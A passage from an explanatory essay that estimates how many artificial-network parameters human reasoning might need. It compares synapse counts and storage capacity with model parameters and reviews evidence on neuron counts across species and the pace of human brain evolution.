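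He makes an exception for very simple animals, such as a microscopic worm, which has so few neurons that it probably uses every quirk in their behaviour. But he thinks the algorithms behind human intelligence need simple, dependable operations, which are unlikely to match everything a neuron does.

The analogy with chips is imperfect because engineers design transistors so that their quirks won't matter, whereas evolution can exploit any quirk that helps. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) also provides some evidence that complex units are useful. It reports on networks trained to add spoken digits and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, with artificial neurons that ranged from simple to complex. For a fixed total number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. In the text task, quadrupling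 the parameters of the main layer changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 internal memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25.

This suggests that evolution could have had a good reason to make neurons complicated, but not that a synapse is worth thousands of parameters, because the internal complexity in these networks used parameters that could otherwise have gone to more neurons or connections. Only settings that experience can adjust independently in each cell add to the brain's parameter count. If a neuron had 100 such settings besides its synapses, they would add between 1 and 10 percent to a count of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

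High estimates of the number of parameters per synapse also fit poorly with what artificial networks can do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, notes that people often take neuroscience to imply thousands of parameters per synapse. GPT-3 would then be less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the brain, but it seems to know and do more than that difference in size would imply. Even at one parameter per synapse, which makes GPT-3 a thousandth of the brain's size, Gwern thinks the brain looks wasteful. This argument relies on an impression of GPT-3's abilities, not a measurement, and concerns knowledge more than reasoning.

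### How much a synapse can store

Synapses and parameters can also be compared by how many different values each can hold. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a synapse that could take any of 16 strengths would hold four bits.

Larger synapses are generally stronger, so a synapse's strength can be estimated from its size in a microscope image. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used this to estimate how precisely the brain sets synaptic strength. In a reconstruction of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, the researchers found single axons that made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses had received the same signals and belonged to the same receiving cell, so the learning rule should have made them equally strong. Any difference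 in their size therefore indicates how imprecise the rule is. The differences were small enough for the full range of sizes to hold about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

Carlsmith treats 4.7 bits as a minimum, but later measurements by some of the researchers who produced that figure were lower. In another part of the rat hippocampus, synapses held about 2.7 bits each, rising to 3.7 after strong stimulation. A 2024 reanalysis of the original region with a different method gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

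Developers commonly store each parameter of a language model in 16 bits, but a trained model usually still works well with its parameters rounded to about four bits. If a synapse holds 4.7 bits, it is roughly equivalent to one parameter by this measure, and 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 59 terabytes. This is consistent with AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, which reports that neuroscientists generally estimate the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes by assuming about one byte (eight bits) per synapse.

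The brain can also store information in the locations of its synapses, because it grows new ones and removes old ones. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a new synapse that can form at any of n places stores at most log₂ n bits in its location. With 1,000 possible places, this is about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength can store. This limit assumes an ideal observer who can see every synapse, whereas a brain has to recover the information from the firing of its neurons.

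Noise reduces how much information a synapse can store. A synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptors it has, and this number fluctuates at random. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* explains that these fluctuations blur the pattern of synaptic strengths and can erase the information stored in it, so the brain has to spend energy to preserve that information.

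Many synapses also duplicate one another. In the pairs that Bartol and colleagues measured, two synapses of nearly equal strength connected the same two cells, where an artificial network would use one weight. AI Impacts notes that not all synapses appear to store information and that those that do are not entirely independent. Byrnes suspects that some cortical synapses are innate parts of the learning machinery, but he thinks leaving these out would reduce the count by less than half.

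### Vision, movement and copied detectors

Much of the brain does things other than higher reasoning, such as controlling breathing and movement and processing smells. A machine that only had to reason could leave these out, but this would lower the upper bound only modestly. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but at most a few percent of its synapses, and the visual cortex makes up about 18 percent of the cortex. Byrnes guesses that excluding all processing irrelevant to general intelligence would reduce the total by perhaps a factor of two. Even if nine-tenths of the brain had nothing to do with reasoning, the bound would fall only to 10¹³.

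The visual cortex also contains many copies of the same edge detectors. To recognize an object, the brain first has to find edges everywhere in the field of view. The visual cortex does this with small columns of cells, each responsible for one tiny part of the scene. Byrnes believes there are hundreds of thousands of these columns. One column can't use another's synapses, so each has to learn to detect edges for itself.

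Convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition program, avoid the duplication by reusing weights. An edge detector that looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, and the network applies the same 25 at every position in the image. If each of 200,000 columns had its own copy of the detector, they would need 5 million synapses for the same job.

Here, many synapses clearly correspond to one parameter, but Byrnes admits that he has no explanation this simple for most of the rest of the cortex. He suggests that the same may be true more generally, because a brain can't reuse its synapses the way a chip can reuse its weights. If a thousand different calculations depend on the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to represent it.

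### Byrnes's storage estimate

Byrnes then estimated how much an adult has actually learned. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that language models of 2022 had also learned, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guessed from a rough comparison with those models that this tenth holds 10¹⁰ bits after compression. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he noted that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 gigabytes, and even that rate seemed too high to him.

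In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the text alone might take 3 gigabytes compressed, and possibly much more, since Peek could also memorize phone books.

Trained networks store only a few bits of usable information per parameter. At three bits per parameter, storing 100 gigabytes would take about 270 billion parameters, which is less than 1 percent of the number of synapses in the brain. This is the strongest argument that one parameter per synapse is far too many, but it depends heavily on the comparison with language models. If the language areas of the cortex hold much more than those models do, the estimate is too low.

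The AI researcher Jacob Cannell raised this objection to a draft, finding it implausible that a language model could store 100 times as much linguistic information as a more capable human brain. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is mostly in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which depends little on how much they have stored. Cannell also argued, as Byrnes understood him, that a more compact memory would take more computing to use. Byrnes doubted this too, but he became somewhat less confident after the exchange. He still lists the possibility that "we should be counting human brain synapses", in which case a machine would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

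In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes also gives a reason why learning can take more parameters than using what has been learned. He suggests that the cortex keeps track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. Once learning is over, an engineer could discard the false ideas and compress the rest. So even if 270 billion parameters could hold everything an adult knows, a system of that size might not be able to learn it.

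### Parameters and operations per second

Carlsmith's best-known figure, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, measures the brain's speed rather than its size. He started from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses per second. He then allowed 1 to 100 operations per pulse to cover the behaviour of dendrites and the changes involved in learning, which gives the full range. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 percent.

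Estimates of the brain's operations per second and of its parameters both start with the number of synapses, but only the first also depends on how often neurons fire, so 10¹⁵ operations per second does not imply 10¹⁵ parameters. If every neuron fired ten times as often, the brain would perform ten times as many operations per second with the same synapses. Reusing weights also reduces the number of parameters without reducing the number of operations. The edge detector above has only 25 weights, but applying it at 200,000 positions takes 5 million multiplications.

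Programmers can sometimes use more computation to save memory. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of a brain whose synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This can work when a program created the wiring, but it could not recover synaptic strengths that a brain had learned from experience. Carlsmith says that a computer would need enough memory as well as enough operations per second, and that he did not estimate how much memory.

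### Low, middle and high estimates

The upper bound has to allow enough parameters for everything in the brain that reasoning might depend on, so a high estimate of the brain's parameter equivalent raises it. The low estimate does not lower the bound, because that estimate describes a compressed version of the brain's knowledge, which nobody has built and which might not reason. It is still a reason to think the bound is loose.

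| Estimate | Parameter equivalent | Assumptions | Effect on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 3 × 10¹¹ | An adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes of useful information, as Byrnes estimates; a parameter holds about three bits; the system does not have to learn everything for itself | Leaves the proven bound where it is, but suggests that a trained system could be several hundred times smaller |
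| Middle | about 10¹⁴ | The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses; each holds three to five bits and is worth one parameter; the neuron's other complexity adds little | Keeps the bound at 10¹⁴ |
| High | about 10¹⁵ | Cortical neurons have 10,000 synapses each; every synapse is worth six parameters, as in the smallest network that Spieler and colleagues fitted; all of this detail matters for reasoning | Raises the bound tenfold |

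## Whether the human brain is an enlarged primate brain

Premise 4, that human reasoning came mostly from enlarging an ape-like brain, is partly a claim about the number of neurons. If the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, enlargement explains that number, though it may not explain how the neurons connect.

Until 2009, nobody had counted the neurons in a whole human brain. Textbooks put the number at 100 billion, but none of the senior neuroscientists Herculano-Houzel's group asked could name a study behind it (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, 2009). The standard method, stereology, counts cells in small samples from thin slices of tissue and scales the counts up by volume. Neuron density varies greatly across the brain, so estimating the total for a whole brain requires many samples.

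### Counting cells in dissolved tissue

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem in 2005 by destroying the brain's structure before they counted. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers separate the brain into its main parts, cut these into small blocks and weigh each one. They grind every block in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A dye makes the nuclei glow under a microscope. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in four tiny samples, and multiply the average concentration by the total volume.

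This gives the total number of cells of all kinds. To pick out the neurons, the researchers add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in those of other brain cells. They examine at least 500 nuclei and calculate the fraction the antibody has marked. If a block yields 200 million nuclei and the antibody marks 30 percent of them, the block contained 60 million neurons.

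### How rodent and primate brains grow

Neuron counts show that within a group of mammals, brain mass M rises with the number of neurons N roughly as M ∝ Nᵃ, where a depends on the group. For rodents a is 1.55, so a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 35 times as heavy. For primates a is 1.06, so ten times as many neurons make the brain only about 11 times as heavy. Rodent species with more neurons also have bigger neurons, whereas the average primate neuron, including its branches, stays about the same size. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while the capybara, a rodent, has only 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain.

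Herculano-Houzel used these rules to predict the contents of a 1.5-kilogram brain. The sample behind the primate rule included monkeys and their smaller relatives but no apes or humans, so the human count was a fair test of the rule.

| Number of neurons | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg, predicted | Primate brain of 1.5 kg, predicted | Human brain, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
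| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has 92 percent of the neurons predicted by the primate scaling rule and seven times the number predicted by the rodent rule. Most of the agreement with the primate rule comes from the cerebellum, though, which holds 80 percent of the neurons. The cortex, which matters more for reasoning, has about a third fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel describes the human cortex as slightly below expectations, which seems to understate the shortfall. If the shortfall is real, each human cortical neuron has about a third more tissue than in the predicted brain, and so more room for branches and synapses.

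The cortex makes up 82 percent of the human brain's mass but has only 19 percent of its neurons. That share of neurons is ordinary, since it was between 13 and 28 percent in 15 of the 18 species then counted. In most mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, and the human brain has a similar ratio.

The usual figure of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain, about a third of the human number, is itself a prediction from the primate rule. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, researchers have since counted 6 to 7 billion neurons in the chimpanzee's cortex, so humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

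### Brain size relative to the body

Before these counts, the case for an exceptional human brain usually relied on the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. The human quotient is about 7 when the expected mass is based on mammals in general and about 3 when it is based on other primates. The idea was that a larger body needs a larger brain to run it, and any brain mass beyond that is available for thinking.

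The encephalization quotient, which compares a brain's size with the size expected for the animal's body, is a poor guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The human quotient also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. In Herculano-Houzel's sample, which left out the great apes, the human brain was within 10 percent of the size expected for the body. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, with unusually large bodies for their brains. An estimate of how many parameters reasoning takes should not be corrected for body size, because neurons that help control a large body still count toward the brain's total, and gaining weight does not reduce the brain's capacity.

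### The dispute over 86 billion

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small shows only that the average for men is probably between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a probable range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter on average, but the heavier brains among them did not have more neurons.

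Lent (2025) replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressing how hard it is to study human brains after death but also advising caution in using the number. The neuroscientist Christopher von Bartheld also replied and, according to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), conceded that no single number fits everyone but defended the search for approximate ranges. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* provides some independent support. It reports counts from four Danish brains without the cerebellum and finds the original team's results for the same regions to be within the normal range.

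The lower figure of 67 billion neurons only slightly weakens the claim that the human brain follows the primate rule. For a brain of the women's average weight, 1,291 grams, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion. The observed count is 17 percent below the primate prediction and six times the rodent prediction.

Differences between individuals are a bigger problem. Pittella compares three studies of the human cortex, whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had about twice as many neurons as others. The highest average would remove most of the shortfall from the primate prediction, and the lowest would make it much larger. The smallest individual count was 7.2 billion, barely more than a chimpanzee has. Illness or a counting error might explain that result. If the count is accurate, the number of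 cortical neurons alone cannot distinguish people from chimpanzees.

### The elephant's cerebellum

An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives a total of 257 billion, of which 251 billion are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex but has only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number.

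In 2009 Herculano-Houzel suggested that elephants and whales might follow something close to the rodent rule, which gave the elephant 23 billion neurons in all and 3 billion in the cortex. The cortex estimate was fairly close, but the total was too low by a factor of eleven. Her group now attributes the extra neurons, which are in the cerebellum, to sensation and movement rather than thought. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that the trunk has about 90,000 separate muscle bundles and suggests that controlling them may partly explain the elephant's large cerebellum.

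So the total number of neurons is a bad measure of reasoning ability, and the number in the cortex is a better one. But the upper bound of 10¹⁴ parameters comes from counting synapses, and these animals may rank differently by synapse count. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel notes that the few available measurements suggest synapse density is similar across species. If that holds for elephants, an elephant's cortex has roughly twice as many synapses as a person's. At one parameter per synapse, the elephant would have the larger network even though people reason better.

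The evidence on synaptic density is limited, but humans may not have more adjustable connections than elephants, even though they have more cortical neurons. Neuron counts therefore can't safely be used as parameter counts.

### Whales and dolphins

For whales, the two counting methods give very different answers. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on ten brains to estimate that the long-finned pilot whale, a large species of dolphin, has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that human cognitive superiority does not come from having the most cortical neurons. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal.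 *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026) gives their killer whale estimate as 43.1 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half the brain of one minke whale and estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons. An earlier stereological study of the same species had reported 12.8 billion. The new count fits the rule for artiodactyls, the hoofed mammals such as cattle and giraffes from which whales descend, and the team used that rule to predict neuron numbers in other whales. The table's figure for the long-finned pilot whale comes from applying their equation to the average weight of the ten brains.

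| Cortical neurons | Estimate from thin slices | Dissolved tissue, or prediction from it |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion, counted |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 billion | about 3.5 billion, predicted |
| Killer whale | 43.1 billion | 4.7 billion, predicted |
| Human | 21 to 26 billion | 16 billion, counted |

The minke whale team blames undersampling for the high figures. The earlier study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The killer whale estimate used only four sites. It also weighted every layer of the cortex equally, which made the average density too high because the outermost layer is thick and has very few neurons.

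These criticisms are fair for the killer whale but explain the other results less well. A small random sample makes an estimate imprecise but does not bias it. Counting about 200 cells gives a random error of around 7 percent, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. The samples would have had to land repeatedly in dense tissue to produce a fourfold or tenfold overestimate. For human brains, the same two methods give estimates that differ by less than a factor of two.

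The neuron count from dissolved tissue could also be wrong. If the antibody had failed to mark most of the whale's cortical neurons, the researchers would have counted them as other cells. They note that their count of other cells, 133 billion, is close to an earlier estimate, but this doesn't rule out the error, because 10 billion unmarked neurons would barely change that count. Stronger evidence comes from the same animal's cerebellum, where the antibody marked 54 billion neurons, which makes a general failure unlikely.

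One animal cannot settle the matter, and nobody has yet made a convincing count of the neurons in a killer whale or pilot whale with the newer method. A 2018 dissertation used it on a short-finned pilot whale and counted 11.8 billion neurons, about four times the prediction. According to *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?*, Herculano-Houzel said the specimen had spent too long in preservative for the researchers to be sure which nuclei belonged to neurons. She had a better-preserved beluga whale to examine next.

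If the high counts for whales are right, having more cortical neurons than a person is not enough for higher reasoning, and something else about the human brain must make the difference. If the low counts are right, whales fall between monkeys and great apes, and humans still have the most cortical neurons. Either result is compatible with premise 4, because whales are not primates and their brains are not evidence of how an ape's brain would grow.

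### Crows and parrots

Bird brains hold many neurons for their size. A grey parrot has 1.6 billion neurons in a brain of under 9 grams, while an owl monkey has 1.5 billion in almost 16 grams. Extra weight makes flying harder, which probably favoured small, tightly packed cells. Most of a bird's neurons are in the pallium, its counterpart of the cortex, whereas most of a mammal's are in the cerebellum.

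Some birds do as well as apes on particular tasks. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor inhibitory control despite smaller brains*, put food inside a transparent tube with open ends. An animal had to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, less than a fifth of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex. That smaller number was enough for this task, though resisting an impulse is very different from following a proof.

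In the AI Impacts survey of two parrots and two monkeys, the animals with more neurons scored higher largely because of tool use, where the gap was more than three and a half points on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no reports of wild grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools, but grey parrots can learn to use them in captivity. Part of the gap may therefore reflect these animals' wariness of unfamiliar objects, or how little people have observed them in the wild.

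AI Impacts concluded that neither the bird nor the primate layout of neurons seems greatly superior. That would mean at least two arrangements of neurons evolved that support similar behaviour, which makes it less likely that intelligence depends on one special design. However, the comparison favoured the birds, because the researchers matched the animals by neurons in the whole brain and birds have a larger share of theirs in the pallium. If intelligence depends on the number of pallial neurons, the parrots should have outperformed the monkeys. Either the survey was too rough to detect their advantage, or each cortical neuron contributed more in the monkeys.

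No bird has anything like 16 billion pallial neurons, so the comparison can show that a bird's layout works at the size of a small monkey's brain, but not whether it would still work at human size.

### Did the prefrontal cortex grow out of proportion?

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps people plan and keep a goal in mind. If it had grown much faster than the rest of the cortex, the brain's proportions would have changed as well as its size.

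Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution*, counted the neurons in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This region held about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. In humans, that is about 1.3 billion of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex.

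Smaers and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *Exceptional evolutionary expansion of prefrontal cortex in great apes and humans*. They compared the volume of the prefrontal cortex with that of other cortical regions in monkeys, apes and humans. Humans and great apes had more prefrontal cortex than the trend among monkeys would predict.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. A landmark such as the corpus callosum is easy to find in every species, but its position relative to the boundary of the prefrontal cortex, which anatomists draw from the arrangement of cells, varies between species. The teams also measured different things. A region can take up more of the cortex without holding a larger share of the cortex's neurons if neuronal branches and connections fill the extra space.

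The date of the expansion matters more to premise 4 than its size. Smaers and colleagues place its origin at the root of the great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago, so chimpanzees inherited it too. The human brain could be exceptional compared with monkey brains and still be an enlarged ape brain, which is all the premise requires. The dispute would undermine the premise only if most of the expansion had happened after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

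Other parts of the cortex may also have changed in proportion. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that in humans, association areas, which combine information from several sources, take up a greater share of the cortical surface, while the areas that first receive sensory signals or control movement take up a smaller share. Having more of the same tissue available for abstract thought could help explain how it improved without any new kind of circuit.

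### Wiring and cell properties

Enlarging a brain changes its wiring even without other evolutionary changes. If every neuron in a larger cortex kept long-distance connections to the same fraction of the others, the cables would soon take up most of the brain. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that in primates, the number of cortical neurons that send fibres into the white matter, which carries the brain's long-distance connections, rises only as the total number of cortical neurons to the power of 0.84. A person has two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, but should have only about 2.2 times as many with long-distance fibres. The fraction of neurons with these fibres would be roughly 14 percent lower in the person, so a larger cortex relies more on local circuits.

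White matter still takes up a larger share of bigger brains, because the fibres have to be longer. It makes up 9 percent of the brain in a pygmy marmoset, one of the smallest monkeys, and about 35 percent in humans. Both changes follow trends found across primates. They make human wiring different from that of chimpanzees, but an increase in brain size alone would produce them.

Other differences are harder to explain by brain size. Neurons in the cortex form narrow vertical groups called minicolumns, which are wider in parts of the human prefrontal cortex than in other primates. *Evolution of the human brain* attributes the extra width to the space around the cell bodies, where branches and synapses lie, and takes it as a sign that local circuits changed after the split from chimpanzees. It also notes that the differences in width are minor compared with those in the size of the whole cortex.

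Bianchi and colleagues (2013), in *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex*, stained pyramidal neurons from four cortical areas in chimpanzees and found that human ones had longer and more branched dendrites in every area. The longer dendrites fit the finding that the human cortex has fewer neurons than predicted, which leaves more tissue for each one. Longer dendrites also have room for more synapses, so the human advantage in synapses may be larger than the advantage in neurons. A chimpanzee's parameter equivalent would then be a smaller fraction of a human's than its neuron count suggests.

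Human neurons may also differ electrically from those of other primates. In *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2021) recorded from one type of large cortical neuron in ten species of mammal. They studied ion channels, which are pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. In nine species, the current that certain channels could carry rose regularly with the size of the neuron, but in humans it was much lower than neuron size would predict. The nine species included monkeys but no apes, so the change may be older than the human line. The experiment did not test whether the change improves reasoning, and its only effect might be to save energy.

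These findings weaken the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with the same proportions, but none of them shows that higher reasoning requires any particular change.

### What "scaled-up" can mean

Herculano-Houzel's description of the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain refers to its number of cells. She says that changes in the size of particular cortical areas, in white matter and in parts of the cerebellum may also contribute to human thought. She counted cells in large divisions, such as the whole cortex, by grinding the tissue into a uniform liquid. This makes the counts accurate but destroys every connection between neurons.

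The minke whale shows that a cortex can change a lot while its cell numbers still follow a rule. On the newer count, the whale's cortex has the cell numbers expected of a very large hoofed mammal. Yet it has almost no layer IV, the layer that receives most sensory input in people and other primates. Mortensen and colleagues add that its areas for hearing and vision are next to each other near the top of the brain, whereas land mammals have them at the side and the back. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites than a giraffe's, with fewer of the small spines on which many synapses form. If evolution could rearrange a whale's cortex this much without breaking the rule for cell numbers, it could also have changed a few circuits in an ape's cortex while the human count still fit the rule.

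It is somewhat informative that the human brain follows the rule, because not every species does. A raccoon has twice as many cortical neurons as expected for the mass of its cortex, and a brown bear has only a quarter as many. The human brain could have been a similar exception, but its neurons are not packed far more densely than those of other primates. Whatever makes people better at reasoning therefore did not require a new way of packing neurons.

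Brain size alone also does not easily explain why humans can do mathematics and gorillas cannot. If the same rule covers the great apes, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a person about three times as many as a gorilla. The second increase is smaller in the cortex, where a baboon has 2.9 billion neurons, a gorilla an estimated 8 to 9 billion and a person 16 billion. Tripling the number of cortical neurons in a baboon-like animal did not produce mathematics, so a size-based explanation needs a reason why doubling a gorilla's would. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because they work in combination, or may jump once a brain passes a threshold. Both are possible, but her cell counts are not evidence for either, and they are also consistent with a change in wiring.

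## How fast the human brain evolved and how much selection could change

Cell counts cannot show how much of the brain's wiring changed after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, but we can also ask how much could have changed in that time. Premise 3 is that higher reasoning appeared quickly, and premise 5 is that evolution therefore had little chance to refine it.

### The fossil skulls

Brains almost never fossilise, but fossil skulls show the size of the space that held the brain, called the endocranial volume. Each millilitre of that space held roughly a gram of brain. The table lists typical volumes for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

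| Hominin | Approximate dates | Typical endocranial volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years ago | 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | 4 to 2 million years ago | 450 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years ago | 600 to 650 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 600 to 1,200 ml, rising over time |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 300,000 years ago | 1,200 ml |
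| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to the present | 1,350 to 1,500 ml |

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Australopithecus* had a brain volume similar to that of living great apes. Hominin brains therefore stayed close to ape size for more than half of the time since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. Most of the growth happened in the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations of 25 years each. Average brain volume peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. It has fallen a little since then, so the people who invented mathematics had slightly smaller brains than their late Stone Age ancestors.

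Brain size also grew unevenly. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined data from fourteen studies and grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals. Brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago.

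Gingerich also estimated how far the average moved from one generation to the next. The median step was 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average). Biologists find almost the same median rate in living populations. If brain size varies by about 10 percent within a species, a threefold increase is about eleven standard deviations. If every step had been upward, that increase would have taken about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years. It actually took about a thousand times as long, so most of the steps must have cancelled out, some making brains larger and others smaller. The human brain grew quickly by geological standards, but far more slowly than selection can change the size of an organ.

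### Steady growth or sudden jumps

Anthropologists disagree about whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped in size when new species appeared and changed little in between. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these views using 285 fossil individuals. Their statistical model separated changes over time within a species from differences between earlier and later species, which earlier work had often mixed. It also accounted for body size and how closely the species were related.

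Within a species, more recent skulls tended to be larger relative to body size. After the model accounted for this trend, neither a species' date nor the number of times its lineage had split had a significant additional effect. Differences in skull size between species followed differences in body size. Growth within species was faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) had also found accelerating growth relative to body size.

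The data are thin for such a detailed conclusion. Of the 285 individuals, 184 had no body-mass estimate of their own, so the researchers drew values at random from the range for their species. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 such datasets, each with a different possible family tree, and also tried other ways of assigning the fossils to species. The main result held each time.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* takes the opposite view, arguing that social pressures or other processes within species should have produced smooth growth, whereas the fossils often show long periods without change. The two findings may be partly compatible, because the average across several species can stay level while brains grow within each of them, if small-brained species survive alongside large-brained ones.

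The difference matters for premise 5 because gradual growth gives selection more chances to adjust everything else. Each slightly larger brain had to work well enough for its owner to raise children, so later changes could correct problems caused by earlier ones. A sudden jump would leave more to correct afterwards, although the long plateaus that Gingerich found would have allowed time for those corrections.

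### When reasoning began

Skulls show when brains grew, but archaeologists have to rely on artifacts to estimate when reasoning developed. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, from a time when no known hominin had a brain much larger than an ape's. Symmetrical handaxes appeared about 1.8 million years ago. By 300,000 years ago, toolmakers were shaping a stone in advance so that a single blow would produce the flake they wanted, which suggests planning over several steps. Beads and engraved patterns became more common about 100,000 years ago, and written arithmetic is about 5,000 years old.

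Any of these could mark the start of higher reasoning, depending on how strictly one defines it, so the possible dates range from more than three million years ago to a few thousand years ago. Even with a fixed definition, the oldest surviving tool or engraving shows only that the ability behind it existed by then. People may have reasoned for a very long time before their reasoning left traces in stone.

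Premise 3 is safest under the strictest definition of higher reasoning. Five thousand years is about 200 generations, and for most of that time few people learned any mathematics. Mathematical skill can have had little effect on how many children people raised, so selection has had little opportunity to adapt the brain to mathematics. The abilities people use to follow a proof must have evolved for other purposes. This argument supports premise 5 better than the growth of the skull does, because it does not depend on how quickly brains became large.

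### What the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can carry two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of the sequence probably does nothing. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the part under detectable selection at less than 15 percent, which would be under 120 megabytes. They also suggest that the rest could hold considerable information in total, spread thinly over many sites.

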